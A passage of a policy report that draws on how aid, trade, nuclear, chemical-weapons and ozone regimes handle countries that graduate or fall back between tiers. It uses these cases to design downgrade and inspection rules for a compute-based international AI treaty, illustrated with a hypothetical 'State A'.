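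Some governments have refused to join the UN's list of least developed countries even when they qualified. Zimbabwe objected at five reviews between 2006 and 2018, Papua New Guinea at two and Ghana at one. Evidently, some governments care more about avoiding the label than about getting easier terms. A state might likewise refuse to move to an AI treaty's lighter tier if the heavier one came with a seat on the treaty's council.

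### How Bangladesh and Nepal got more time

More often, countries avoid falling back after graduation by staying on the UN list of least developed countries. The General Assembly deferred Angola's scheduled exit in 2023. According to the OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients*, Angola no longer met the exit criteria at the 2024 review and so remained a least developed country. The Solomon Islands got three extra years and is now due to leave in December 2027.

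Bangladesh was due to leave the UN's least developed country (LDC) category on 24 November 2026. Less than a month before that date, the General Assembly postponed its exit to 24 November 2029, citing economic uncertainties, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities (Xinhua, *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation*, 2026). Nepal got three more years at the same session. Both countries would otherwise have lost duty-free access to the European market.

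Bangladesh asked for the delay, the expert committee recommended it, and the Economic and Social Council then passed the request on, according to The Daily Star's *UN body refers Bangladesh's 3-year LDC extension request to General Assembly*. A country reaches this stage only after meeting the exit criteria at two reviews in a row. Under the committee's 2025 approach, it can qualify for an extension without falling back below those criteria if external shocks have seriously disrupted its preparations.

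That test is sensible when the danger is that exporters suddenly lose their main market. It would work poorly for entry to the heavy tier of an AI treaty, because State A could complete about 90 training runs of 10²⁶ operations during a three-year deferral. A treaty could give State A more time to pay its share of the budget, but not more time to admit inspectors.

### The OECD list and Palau's quick return

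The Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a list of the countries eligible for official development assistance. Donors can still help a country that isn't on the list, but that aid doesn't count towards their aid targets. A country normally leaves the list if the World Bank has classed it as high-income for three consecutive years at the time of the committee's review, which usually happens every three years. The committee's members have to agree to the removal by consensus.

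For decades the committee had no general rule for returning countries to its list of aid recipients. Libya left the list in 2000 and reappeared in 2005, but as part of a redesign of the whole system, in which donors abolished a separate list for more advanced countries. The committee adopted a rule in October 2018. Hurricanes had badly damaged several Caribbean islands the year before, and Britain was pressing for the right to count help for wealthy islands as aid. Chadwick (2018), in *Donors agree to new rules on untied aid and eligibility*, reported that a country would qualify to return after one year below the high-income line, then $12,055 per person, if it consented.

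The committee later sped up the process. If figures published in July show that a former recipient fell below the line in the previous year, the country can return immediately, and its eligibility is backdated to 1 January. An OECD article dates this change to 2020, but the OECD's history of the list dates it to 2022. The later date is almost certainly right, because the OECD's *Strengthened Process for Graduation from the DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2025) cites a 2022 committee document as the source of the mechanism.

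Palau, a Pacific island state that depends heavily on tourism, returned to the list in 2022. Its exit probably took effect on 1 January 2022, not in 2021 as accounts usually say, because Hellenic Aid's *DAC List of ODA Recipients (2020 review)* records a one-year delay to all exits. If so, the backdated return cancelled the exit completely. That would explain why the OECD's history lists Antigua and Barbuda among the countries that left in 2022 but doesn't mention Palau.

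Backdating works for aid because it mostly changes how donors record money they have already spent. It wouldn't work for inspections. If a treaty body found in July that State A had rebuilt its stock in January, it could backdate the duty to pay, but inspectors couldn't go back and watch the training runs they had missed.

Palau is high-income again. Carreon reports in *Palau's OECD graduation delayed as review postponed to 2027* that it will stay eligible for aid longer than expected, because the OECD committee has postponed its 2026 review while it reconsiders the exit criteria. Palau became eligible again after one year below the high-income threshold, but it will lose eligibility only after at least three years above the threshold and a review.

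### Nauru's postponed exit

Nauru, another small Pacific state, hasn't left the list. In 2023 the committee approved its graduation for January 2026. It then postponed the graduation to January 2027, on a proposal that Australia, New Zealand and Austria drafted, according to RNZ's *Nauru's OECD 'graduation' postponed to 2027* (2025).

Nauru received $38.4 million of aid in 2023, about a third of it from Japan and New Zealand. The development researcher Terence Wood told RNZ that both would probably stop giving if Nauru left the list, though New Zealand's foreign ministry said it could keep helping Pacific countries after they graduate. Wood expected Australia, the largest donor, to continue for strategic reasons, and China to see any gap as an opportunity.

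Nauru has a real case for the delay. Its government points out that its income doesn't reflect its vulnerability, which a new UN index ranks as the fifth highest in the world. But two of the governments that proposed the delay are also donors with interests in the region. In an AI treaty, a state's allies might similarly sit on the body that decides when that state's heavier duties begin, and a consensus rule would let any one of them delay the decision.

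### The complaint that countries stay too long

Flexible graduation keeps many better-off countries in IDA. About 60% of IDA-eligible countries have incomes above its cut-off. Guyana, where oil production has soared, had an income of $15,050 per person in the Bank's 2023 review, more than 11 times the cut-off. It was the first high-income country in IDA, and the Bank still planned a transition of several years before Guyana might graduate.

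Small islands are the clearest example. Since 1985 the World Bank has let some of them keep IDA's best terms after their incomes pass the cut-off, because storms and economic shocks hit them unusually hard. It has given this exception to 18 countries, and only St Kitts and Nevis has graduated. Belize and Suriname, which aren't islands, complained that they had no access to IDA although many of the islands with access were richer. The Bank's management accepted much of this argument. It proposed opening the exception to other small states and charging the richest beneficiaries more.

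The OECD list has drawn similar criticism. Euan Ritchie (2026) of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues in *Want to Keep More Countries Eligible for Aid?* that aid budgets are shrinking, so making more countries eligible could leave less for those that need it most. The list already covers 141 countries and territories. Ritchie and Kenny (2026) argue in *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria* that countries should leave the list at a lower income than they do now. Kenny and Ritchie (2026) report in *Don’t Change ODA Graduation Rules To Score Assistance to Rich Small States* that the committee's chair has suggested any loosening would cover only highly aid-dependent countries near the high-income line.

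The OECD's *Draft Vision and Update on Discussions on Country eligibility and ODA graduation* (2026) compares seven possible reforms that the committee has been considering. The committee's early preference was to keep income as the trigger for graduation but add a few other indicators, such as exposure to climate damage. A fuller assessment of each country's readiness would capture more but be less predictable, and members might struggle to agree. Temporary extensions have a similar problem unless their length is fixed, because governments keep arguing about whether they are still justified.

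The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that these regimes should bar countries from returning once they leave. Guyana and the islands stayed in because donors were reluctant to make them leave, and donors would probably be even more reluctant if every exit were permanent.

### Where the comparison with AI stops working

Aid donors want to know whether a country can pay for its own development, and income is a fairly close measure of that. Governments may have some reason to understate their income, but a poorer country generally does need more help. Even so, the Bank found that judging Sri Lanka by income alone led to the wrong result. Compute is a much looser proxy for danger, because State A would keep much of its capability after its chips were gone. An AI treaty therefore needs a second test more than IDA does.

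Mistakes also have very different consequences in the two regimes. If the Bank readmits a country that could have borrowed elsewhere, donors waste some money and other poor countries may get less. The Bank can correct this later by graduating the country again. If an AI treaty wrongly downgrades State A, inspectors leave a country that can still build dangerous systems, and people in other countries, who gain nothing from the downgrade, may be harmed. Restoring State A's duties afterwards wouldn't undo that harm.

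It makes sense for aid regimes to favour the country when the evidence is unclear. The OECD readmits a country after a single bad year, and the UN takes at least six years to remove one from its list. An AI treaty could borrow the UN's gap between entry and exit thresholds, but in unclear cases it should keep the heavier duties.

Countries that return to aid also get more supervision. To come back to IDA, they have to show a commitment to reform, sometimes through an International Monetary Fund programme, and the Bank examines their finances closely. A downgraded State A, by contrast, would get less supervision than before. The treaty could offset some of that reduction by requiring a full inspection of State A's remaining chips and model weights before any duty ended.

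Capability can also recover much faster than income. Among the 13 returns to IDA, the Philippines recovered most quickly, in about two years. State A might need only four and a half months if it could buy chips again, so the UN and OECD's three-year reviews would be far too slow.

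## How do trade regimes treat countries that fall back?

Trade law is a closer match than aid because it has a two-way rule about obligations. The World Trade Organization (WTO) bans export subsidies, which are government payments made on condition that the recipient exports. Annex VII of its subsidies agreement exempts the UN's least developed countries and, in paragraph (b), 21 other poor members. Any of those 21 loses the exemption once its income per person reaches $1,000.

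The original agreement gave countries that had graduated no way to regain the exemption. In June 1999 nine developing countries, including India, Egypt and Indonesia, pointed out that a graduate's income could suddenly fall below the line again. In a paper in the WTO's *Preparations for the 1999 Ministerial Conference* (1999), they asked for such a country to regain the exemption automatically. They also asked for a much higher line, at the top of the World Bank's lower-middle-income group. The revised version that the WTO circulated ten days later kept both requests.

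At Doha in November 2001, ministers kept the $1,000 threshold but added a rule for countries that fall back below it. Under paragraph 10.1 of the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001), a country stays on the list until its income per person reaches $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three consecutive years. It also can't leave while its income per person in current dollars is below $1,000. Under paragraph 10.4, a country that has left "shall be re-included" when its income falls back below $1,000.

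### How one bad year kept Guyana on the list

The WTO's secretariat calculates the figures each year from World Bank data. These are some of the results in the WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013):

| Country | 2009 (1990 dollars) | 2010 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (current dollars) | Still exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | 3,246 | Yes |
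| Sri Lanka | 989 | 1,039 | 1,153 | 2,805 | Yes |
| India | 871 | 926 | 966 | 1,521 | Yes |
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | 2,930 | No |
| Philippines | 1,052 | 1,100 | 1,126 | 2,367 | No |

Guyana's income was above the $1,000 line in 2009 and 2010. A third year above it would have ended the country's exemption, but income fell by about 8% in 2011, so Guyana stayed on the list and would have needed three new years above the line to graduate. Under a one-year test, Guyana would have lost the exemption on its 2009 figure, if not earlier, and could have claimed it back two years later.

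The three-year test keeps some countries from graduating too early and then being downgraded. That is sensible for a poor country, but an AI treaty would have to swap the tests for entering and leaving the higher tier, so that heavy duties start quickly and end slowly.

The calculation is also slow. The secretariat published the figures for 2011 in July 2013, 18 months after the year ended. This delay does little harm for national income, which rarely doubles or halves in a year, but State A could rebuild its lost stock four times in 18 months if it could buy the chips.

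### What the return rule leaves open

Paragraph 10.4 doesn't specify whether to measure income in constant or current dollars, and the choice could determine whether a country ever returns. Egypt, for example, had graduated by 2013. In constant 1990 dollars, its income would have had to fall by just over 6% from the 2011 level to drop below $1,000. In current dollars, it would have had to fall by about two thirds, which is very unlikely without a war.

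An AI treaty would have the same problem with chips, because a state that upgrades can own fewer accelerators and still have more computing power. The problem would also grow faster. Egypt's income in current dollars took 21 years to reach 2.75 times its income in 1990 dollars. If the efficiency of AI methods tripled each year, effective compute would reach 2.75 times physical compute in about 11 months.

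Paragraph 10.4 has no time period either. Paragraph 10.1 requires three consecutive years above the line, so one could argue that a return should take three years below it. The plainer reading is that one year is enough, since the ministers put the three-year requirement only in paragraph 10.1. It's also unclear how much choice the WTO has. "Shall be re-included" sounds mandatory, but the WTO's unofficial guide, *The Doha implementation decision explained*, describes a country that "can be restored" to the list.

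The paragraph also does not name anyone to start the process. The committee that oversees the agreement discusses the yearly figures under an agenda item about "graduation", a heading that appears in the WTO minutes for October 2003 and still appears in the WTO agenda for April 2022. The secretariat's 2013 note cites paragraph 10.1 but not 10.4, although its tables include the countries that have left.

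No country is known to have returned to the list under this rule. Nine members were left by May 2019, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's notice *Designations of Developing and Least-Developed Countries Under the Countervailing Duty Law* (2020). All nine had been among the 16 still listed in 2013, so none of the five that had graduated by 2013 was back on the list in May 2019.

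Most graduates probably had no claim, because their incomes kept growing. The most likely exception is the Republic of Congo, an oil exporter that left the list between 2013 and 2019 and whose economy shrank after oil prices fell in 2014. It wasn't among the nine in 2019. Its income may have stayed above $1,000, so the WTO may not have overlooked it, but nobody was responsible for raising the question on its behalf.

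The committee reviewed new figures in April 2026. The secretariat had also run the calculation for every WTO member at the committee's request, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). It should now be easy to see whether a former member of the list has fallen below the threshold, although governments would still have to agree on which dollar measure to use.

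### India's dispute over when the duty began

Even the better-specified half of the rule led to a WTO dispute. World Trade Scanner's *US Files WTO Challenge Over India Export Subsidy Schemes* reports that India's income was above the line in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The United States argued that India had to end all its export subsidies at once, while India wanted to remove them gradually. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) directly links the US decision to bring a case to India's graduation.

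India's argument had some merit, because the agreement gives a listed country eight years to phase out subsidies on a product in which it has become a strong exporter. It would be odd to give no such period to a country that graduated altogether. India therefore claimed eight years from 2017, according to Regulating for Globalization's *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (2019), which considers the wording on phase-outs unclear.

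The panel rejected the claim in October 2019. The agreement gave developing countries outside Annex VII eight years from the WTO's start to end their export subsidies, and that period ran out at the beginning of 2003, long before India graduated. USTR's *United States Wins WTO Challenge* reports that the panel gave India six months to withdraw subsidies worth over $7 billion a year. India appealed, but the WTO's appeal body soon had too few members to hear cases, so the dispute never got a final ruling.

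Under an AI treaty with a return rule, State A could leave the heavy tier, later rebuild, and ask again for the preparation time given to a new entrant. The treaty should rule that out in advance. State A would already have written its security rules and worked with inspectors, so it would have a much weaker claim to a long phase-in than India had.

### How the European Union restores tariff preferences

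Many rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries through a Generalised System of Preferences (GSP). Losing these preferences is more like graduating from aid than taking on a new obligation, but rich countries have more experience restoring preferences than restoring aid.

Under Regulation 978/2012, which the EU applied in 2026, a country loses the standard preferences if the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three consecutive years. China, Thailand, Ecuador and the Maldives lost them this way at the start of 2015. The European Commission reviews the list every year, and one year back in the lower-middle-income group interrupts the three-year count. A country that falls back can therefore regain eligibility much faster than it lost it.

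The EU can also withdraw preferences for one group of products and leave the rest in place. It does this when a country's share of the EU's GSP imports in that group averages above a set limit over three years. India, Indonesia and Kenya lost preferences for some groups from 2026 to 2028. Because each list covers a fixed period, the EU must review the figures again before extending a suspension. In its list for 2009, it restored preferences to six countries that no longer met the test for removal, including India for jewellery and Thailand for transport equipment.

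These product suspensions are a working example of a partial downgrade, and the expiry date is probably their most useful feature. A duty with an expiry date ends unless the treaty body acts to renew it. That would be dangerous for State A's inspections, which would lapse if the council deadlocked. It would be reasonable for less urgent duties, such as a surcharge on State A's contribution to the budget.

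The EU's experience also shows a weakness of thresholds based on shares. When China and the other three countries left the scheme, the remaining countries' shares of imports under the scheme rose even if their exports did not. The EU raised the general limit from 17.5% to 57% to compensate. If an AI treaty defined its heavy tier by share of the parties' total compute, one large state's withdrawal could push several smaller states into that tier even if they had gained no chips.

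Restoring trade preferences sometimes depends on judgement. Sri Lanka lost a more generous set of EU preferences in 2010 because of its human rights record. It got them back in May 2017, after a change of government and a new application.

### What happened to Venezuela's American preferences

The American scheme is stricter about removing countries and vaguer about restoring them. Section 502 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires the president to end a country's preferences after determining that it has become high-income by the World Bank's measure. The preferences end at the start of the second year after the decision. The president can designate the country again later, but the law doesn't require this if its income falls.

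President Obama determined in September 2015 that Venezuela had become a high-income country, which ended its US trade preferences in January 2017. By then the World Bank had moved Venezuela back down to upper-middle-income, and the country's economy was collapsing. Venezuela had not regained the preferences when the whole programme lapsed at the end of 2020.

An income test alone might not have helped Venezuela, because its relations with the United States were terrible. USTR did classify it as a developing country in February 2020, but for a rule that makes American officials drop cases against very small subsidies. USTR based that classification on the World Bank's high-income line, then $12,375 per person, and other factors. The classification has no effect under any other law, so Venezuela could count as developing in one American scheme and stay outside another.

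The president also has discretion over individual products. The United States withdraws a country's preference for a product when imports of that product from the country exceed certain limits. If imports later fall below the limits, the president may restore the preference, but the country has no right to get it back.

Removals for political reasons have sometimes been easier to reverse, because the country knows what to change. The United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences in 2012 for failing to pay arbitration awards to American companies and restored most of them in January 2018, after Argentina settled the disputes. State A couldn't do anything equivalent if it had lost its chips to sanctions. It might have to offer the most powerful members something unrelated, such as a trade deal or a vote in another forum, in return for a downgrade it already deserved.

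### Whether losing preferences makes countries open up

Some evidence suggests that special treatment changes a country's own policy. *The Perversity of Preferences* (2005), by Çağlar Özden and Eric Reinhardt, compares countries that remained eligible for GSP with countries that had lost it, using data on 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000. The countries that had lost eligibility adopted more liberal trade policies.

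Their explanation is that in ordinary trade negotiations, a government gets lower tariffs abroad by cutting its own, so exporters have a reason to lobby for cuts at home. Exporters lose that reason if foreign governments lower tariffs without asking for cuts in return. Özden and Reinhardt conclude that developing countries may do better by joining reciprocal bargaining fully than by keeping their tariff preferences.

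The main objection is that countries don't lose preferences at random. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan lost their American preferences in 1989 because they had become successful exporters, and Hong Kong and Singapore already had almost no tariffs. Mexico's preferences ended in 1994 because it had joined a free trade agreement with the United States and Canada, which required Mexico to cut tariffs. Özden and Reinhardt report that their result held in many robustness checks, but the effect of losing preferences is hard to separate statistically from the effect of whatever caused the loss.

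The finding is not a good reason to think State A would behave better if it couldn't leave the heavy tier, because opening a data centre to inspectors doesn't give its owner access to a foreign market. The part of the argument about exporters is more useful. If heavy-tier states got easier access to chips in return for their duties, State A's AI companies might lobby against a downgrade. The treaty would then have domestic support that it would lack if the duties came with no benefits.

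### Countries that choose their own status

The WTO has no test for which members are developing, except for the least developed countries. Members declare themselves developing, as *Reimagining the Special and Differential Treatment Provisions* explains. Developing members get "special and differential treatment", which can mean longer deadlines, weaker obligations or technical help.

The United States attacked this system in January 2019 in *Self-Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance*, which points out that the world's income per person, adjusted for prices, had grown by nearly two thirds since the WTO began in 1995. Self-declaration gives a country no reason to acknowledge this growth. According to a page on the Indonesian Supreme Court's website, China and other developing members replied that the treaties guarantee special treatment as a right. The page also notes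 that Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan have said they won't seek special treatment in future agreements.

China made a similar promise on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the special terms it already has, so the promise was a much smaller step than graduation.

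China could probably withdraw its promise not to seek special treatment at the WTO, at least for talks that haven't finished. The promise didn't amend any agreement, and the WTO has no procedure for giving up special treatment or reclaiming it. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements about ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere were binding, but only because France had intended to bind itself. A promise not to "seek" something in negotiations looks more like a bargaining position. Once China has signed a new agreement without special treatment, though, it would need the other members' consent to get easier terms.

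Members can make such a promise firmer. In 2022 they adopted a decision that relaxed patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines in developing countries, and encouraged those that could already make vaccines to give up the right to use it. Under the decision, statements in the WTO's General Council giving up that right counted as binding commitments, including one China had made that May, and the WTO was to record and publish them.

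Other governments can also hold a country to its choices, largely regardless of its income. In its 2020 notice, USTR denied lighter treatment in subsidy cases to Ukraine, Moldova, Armenia and six other countries that either considered themselves developed or hadn't declared themselves developing when they joined the WTO. All nine had incomes below the high-income line. USTR also excluded Colombia and Costa Rica because joining the OECD, or even applying, "indicates that a country is developed".

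### Who should start State A's downgrade

State A shouldn't be able to leave the heavy tier by declaration, since the people at risk from its models are mostly in other countries, but it could safely enter that way. A state with 45,000 accelerators might volunteer for inspections to reassure its neighbours or get easier access to chips, and the treaty could record its promise to accept them as binding. The treaty should also set out how the state can later withdraw that promise, because otherwise it has less reason to volunteer.

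An automatic downgrade needs data that the state doesn't control. The WTO can apply its income test because the World Bank publishes the figures whether or not a member cooperates. It does much worse when it relies on members to report. By the April 2026 meeting, 100 members had not submitted their subsidy notifications for 2025, and 80 had still not submitted theirs for 2021, according to World Trade Scanner. Nineteen members had received extra time, until 2015, to end their export subsidies, and more than ten years later four of them had not sent the final notification. Chip counts are much more like subsidy reports than national income figures, so State A's own figures shouldn't be enough to release it.

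The treaty could make the review automatic, but not the downgrade. If inspectors' yearly figures showed State A below the exit line, the secretariat would have to open a review by a fixed date, without waiting for State A to ask or another party to agree. State A would keep its duties during the review. It would not have to bargain for one, as Venezuela probably would have had to, or rely on a committee to remember that the rule works in both directions.

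## What do weapons and environmental treaties do when capability declines?

Aid and trade regimes ease their terms because a country has become poorer. Weapons and environmental treaties are closer in purpose to an AI treaty, because they exist to protect other countries from a danger. Finke surveyed eight such agreements and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Some allow individual duties to end, and a few also have rules for moving a country between groups.

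### Why nuclear status never changes

The official text of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. These states promise not to help states without nuclear weapons to make them. All other parties must accept international inspection of their nuclear material.

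Because the definition depends on what a state did before 1967, nothing it does later can change its status. If Britain dismantled its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. North Korea has tested several bombs since 2006 and still isn't one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited large arsenals when the Soviet Union broke up. Kelley (2023) recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that they gave the weapons up and joined the treaty.

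A cut-off date suits the nuclear treaty because the five states are exempt from inspections that everyone else must accept. Without the date, a country could gain the same exemption by building a bomb. In an AI treaty the more capable states would have the heavier duties, so a cut-off date would exempt states that became capable after it. Suppose the heavy tier contained every state that owned at least 50,000 accelerators on 1 January 2027. State A would stay in it even if it had only 300 chips left, but a state that bought its first 50,000 in 2028 would never enter.

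### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

South Africa's obligations grew as its capability declined. While it was building nuclear weapons, it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected only three of its facilities. It then dismantled six finished devices and an incomplete seventh, and joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Joining required it to declare all its nuclear material and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

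South Africa submitted its first declaration on 30 October 1991. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the declaration didn't mention the weapons programme, and didn't have to, but it listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need in high concentration. Natural uranium contains only 0.7%.

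Inspectors could weigh and test the declared uranium. It was much harder to show that South Africa had declared all of it, which inspectors call completeness. They started from the fact that an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. It only separates uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste, so the amounts should balance:

*uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste*

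If the declared product and waste contain less than the plant took in, someone may have hidden some of the product. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" at both of the country's enrichment plants. The likely explanation was poor bookkeeping, since managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no proper system for measuring the waste, which was worth little.

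The waste mattered because there was so much of it. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the figures for the pilot plant, which made all the highly enriched uranium. It left about 370 tonnes of waste, which was 0.456% uranium-235 on average, with an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points. On 370 tonnes, that comes to 263 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant's owner put the uncertainty at 526 kilograms, using the common margin of two standard deviations. (Cochran's abstract gives 256 kilograms for the same margin, which doesn't fit the paper's own inputs.)

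Cochran estimates that the plant made the equivalent of 735 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, enough for 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type, or about 55 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. At that rate, the margin of error was enough for more than nine bombs. According to the owner, the discrepancy was less than a fifth of the margin, but that could still have been almost enough for two bombs.

The inspectors reduced the doubt with separate evidence. They used thousands of daily records of the plant's operating condition to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the result was consistent with the declared amount. By then the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. The discrepancy at the pilot plant had also shrunk, partly because inspectors re-examined records of uranium recovered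 after the plant closed.

The second plant made only low-enriched uranium for power stations, so the inspectors left it until later. According to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, the accounts for part of the plant's life used standard values for the waste instead of measurements. The operating logs and new samples showed that much more uranium-235 had gone into the waste than the accounts recorded. Correcting this removed most of the discrepancy.

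The inspectors were lucky that South Africa had kept about 15 years of records, because its agreement required only five. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former inspectors recall reconstructing the plant's history with hand calculators and having the FBI and other agencies check the age of sample documents. If State A might later ask for a downgrade, the treaty should require it to keep its training logs and electricity records from the day it enters the heavy tier.

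### The dismantled weapons and the doubts that remained

President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents. The inspectors therefore had to verify the end of a programme whose weapons and designs were mostly gone. They compared the surviving build logs with the serial numbers on leftover parts and traced all the weapons uranium back to the stock under inspection. But nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices.

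The IAEA also had to decide when something counted as destroyed. A part qualified if its function and critical dimensions were no longer recognisable, or if restoring it would be slower or more expensive than building a new one. South Africa had also drilled two shafts for underground explosions. Workers filled them with sand and concrete, and the agency applied a similar test to them. The standard is sensible because it doesn't require restoration to be impossible.

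How long the verification took depends on what one counts:

| Step | When the IAEA reached it |
|---|---|
| Extent of the dismantling clear | Within about six months of the 1993 disclosure |
| First declaration verified | By 1995 |
| Special oversight of old weapons sites and equipment ended | 2004 |
| First formal conclusion that all nuclear material was in peaceful use or accounted for | 2010 |

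The dates come from Kelley, who took part in the inspections and doesn't think the later years reflected any fear that the programme would restart. Some of the delay came from tedious accounting, such as working out what was in drums of mixed waste. The formal conclusion came 19 years after the first inspections. State A's case could move faster because computers can search its records, but a treaty still shouldn't promise a quick and complete answer.

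Some doubts about South Africa were never resolved. It wouldn't identify its foreign suppliers. Cirincione, Wolfsthal and Rajkumar (2004) cite reports that some of its former weapons and missile scientists were working in the Middle East, taking their tacit knowledge with them, and that its atomic energy corporation had secretly sold equipment to China. Von Baeckmann and colleagues accept that some uncertainty always remains when a large nuclear programme first comes under inspection. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008, which made its own work harder to check.

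South Africa was allowed to keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary inspection, which Kelley attributes to the trust it had earned by cooperating. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* puts the remaining stock at between 100 and 1,000 kilograms. Libya also gave up its programme voluntarily, but the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. Iraq, which had broken its agreement and lost a war, had to let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

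So what each country could keep depended heavily on its past conduct. Yet the standard inspection rules would have let any compliant state hold weapons-grade uranium. Political pressure led to the harsher treatment of Libya, and the UN Security Council imposed it on Iraq. If drafters want State A's record to affect its downgrade, they should say so in the treaty. Otherwise, the most powerful members will probably decide case by case whether it counts.

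### When nuclear inspections end

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for its agreements with most countries, applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. They continue to apply to that material however poor or weak the state becomes.

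The American version of the rule, the NRC's *Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), allows safeguards on nuclear material to end when a state has consumed the material, for example by splitting its atoms in a reactor, or has diluted it so much that it is no longer useful for any nuclear activity that matters to inspectors. Safeguards can also end when the material has become "practicably irrecoverable", like traces of uranium scattered through waste. If the state exports the material, responsibility for it passes to the recipient.

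None of these grounds depends on whether the state could still make more material. New material also comes under safeguards, so this leaves no gap in the system. But a state that closes most of its nuclear industry still has to account for every kilogram left over. The equivalent for State A would be a duty to account for its remaining 30,000 accelerators but not for the 70,000 it had destroyed.

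States with very little nuclear material can have lighter inspections under a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA tightened the standard protocol in 2005, after it became concerned that it knew too little about these states. The new version excludes any state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. It also requires an initial declaration and lets inspectors visit.

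A state loses the lighter terms when its nuclear activities grow. Saudi Arabia asked in 2024 to end its small quantities protocol as it prepared to start its first research reactor. It is less clear whether a state can return to the lighter terms. The standard protocol suspends the detailed rules only "until such time as" the state exceeds the limits or decides to build a facility, and it has no procedure for suspending them again. A state that shut its only reactor and sent the fuel abroad could presumably ask for a new protocol, but the IAEA would have to agree.

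This asymmetric rule is a fairly good one for chips. The tightening in 2005 suggests that even the lightest tier should include a declaration and a right to inspect, because otherwise nobody would know whether a small state had stayed small.

Inspectors also need to use their rights occasionally. The IAEA can in theory demand a special inspection when ordinary ones aren't enough. Kelley argues that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly using it in about 50 years, apart from Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. If State A moved to a lighter tier and the treaty body kept a right to return at short notice, a few routine visits would make a later one look less like an accusation.

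### Chemical plants after the weapons are gone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes the same basic duties on all its members. A state that declared chemical weapons also had to destroy them under inspection and pay for the destruction and the verification. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The duty to destroy a stockpile ends when the stockpile is gone, but the ban on making, keeping or using chemical weapons continues. Civilian chemical plants also remain subject to declaration and inspection, because ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals and equipment.

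The convention goes further for plants that once made weapons. A state normally had to destroy these plants, but could get permission to convert some to peaceful uses, such as making medicines. Members declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other civilian plant.

Inspectors have a right to unimpeded access to the plant for ten years after the organisation's head certifies the conversion. After that, the convention's Executive Council decides what checking should continue. The extra inspections therefore don't end automatically, though they can become lighter.

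This is probably the most useful precedent for State A's empty data centres, which would shorten its rebuild time. The treaty could keep inspecting those sites after the rest of the country had moved to the lighter tier. Ten years would be a long time in AI, but the inspections need not be expensive, since inspectors can easily see whether an empty hall is still empty.

The convention also lets its members respond to violations. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The stockpile Syria declared in 2013 had already been destroyed, so the case showed that a state can destroy all the weapons it has declared while keeping or rebuilding undeclared ones.

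### How countries change groups under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ones per person each year got an extra ten years to comply with the original controls, and a fund to help pay for the change. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

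Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used too much of the controlled substances could lose its extra time to comply and move into the stricter group, but only until 1 January 1999. The protocol doesn't define "developing country", so the parties keep a list and decide on changes at their annual meetings.

The parties first treated South Africa as a developed country, and it took on the stricter duties. In 1997 they accepted it as a developing country, which moved it to the lighter schedule. South Africa agreed not to ask the fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had made before the 1997 meeting. The parties also accepted as developing countries several former Soviet republics whose economies had collapsed, including Armenia in 2002.

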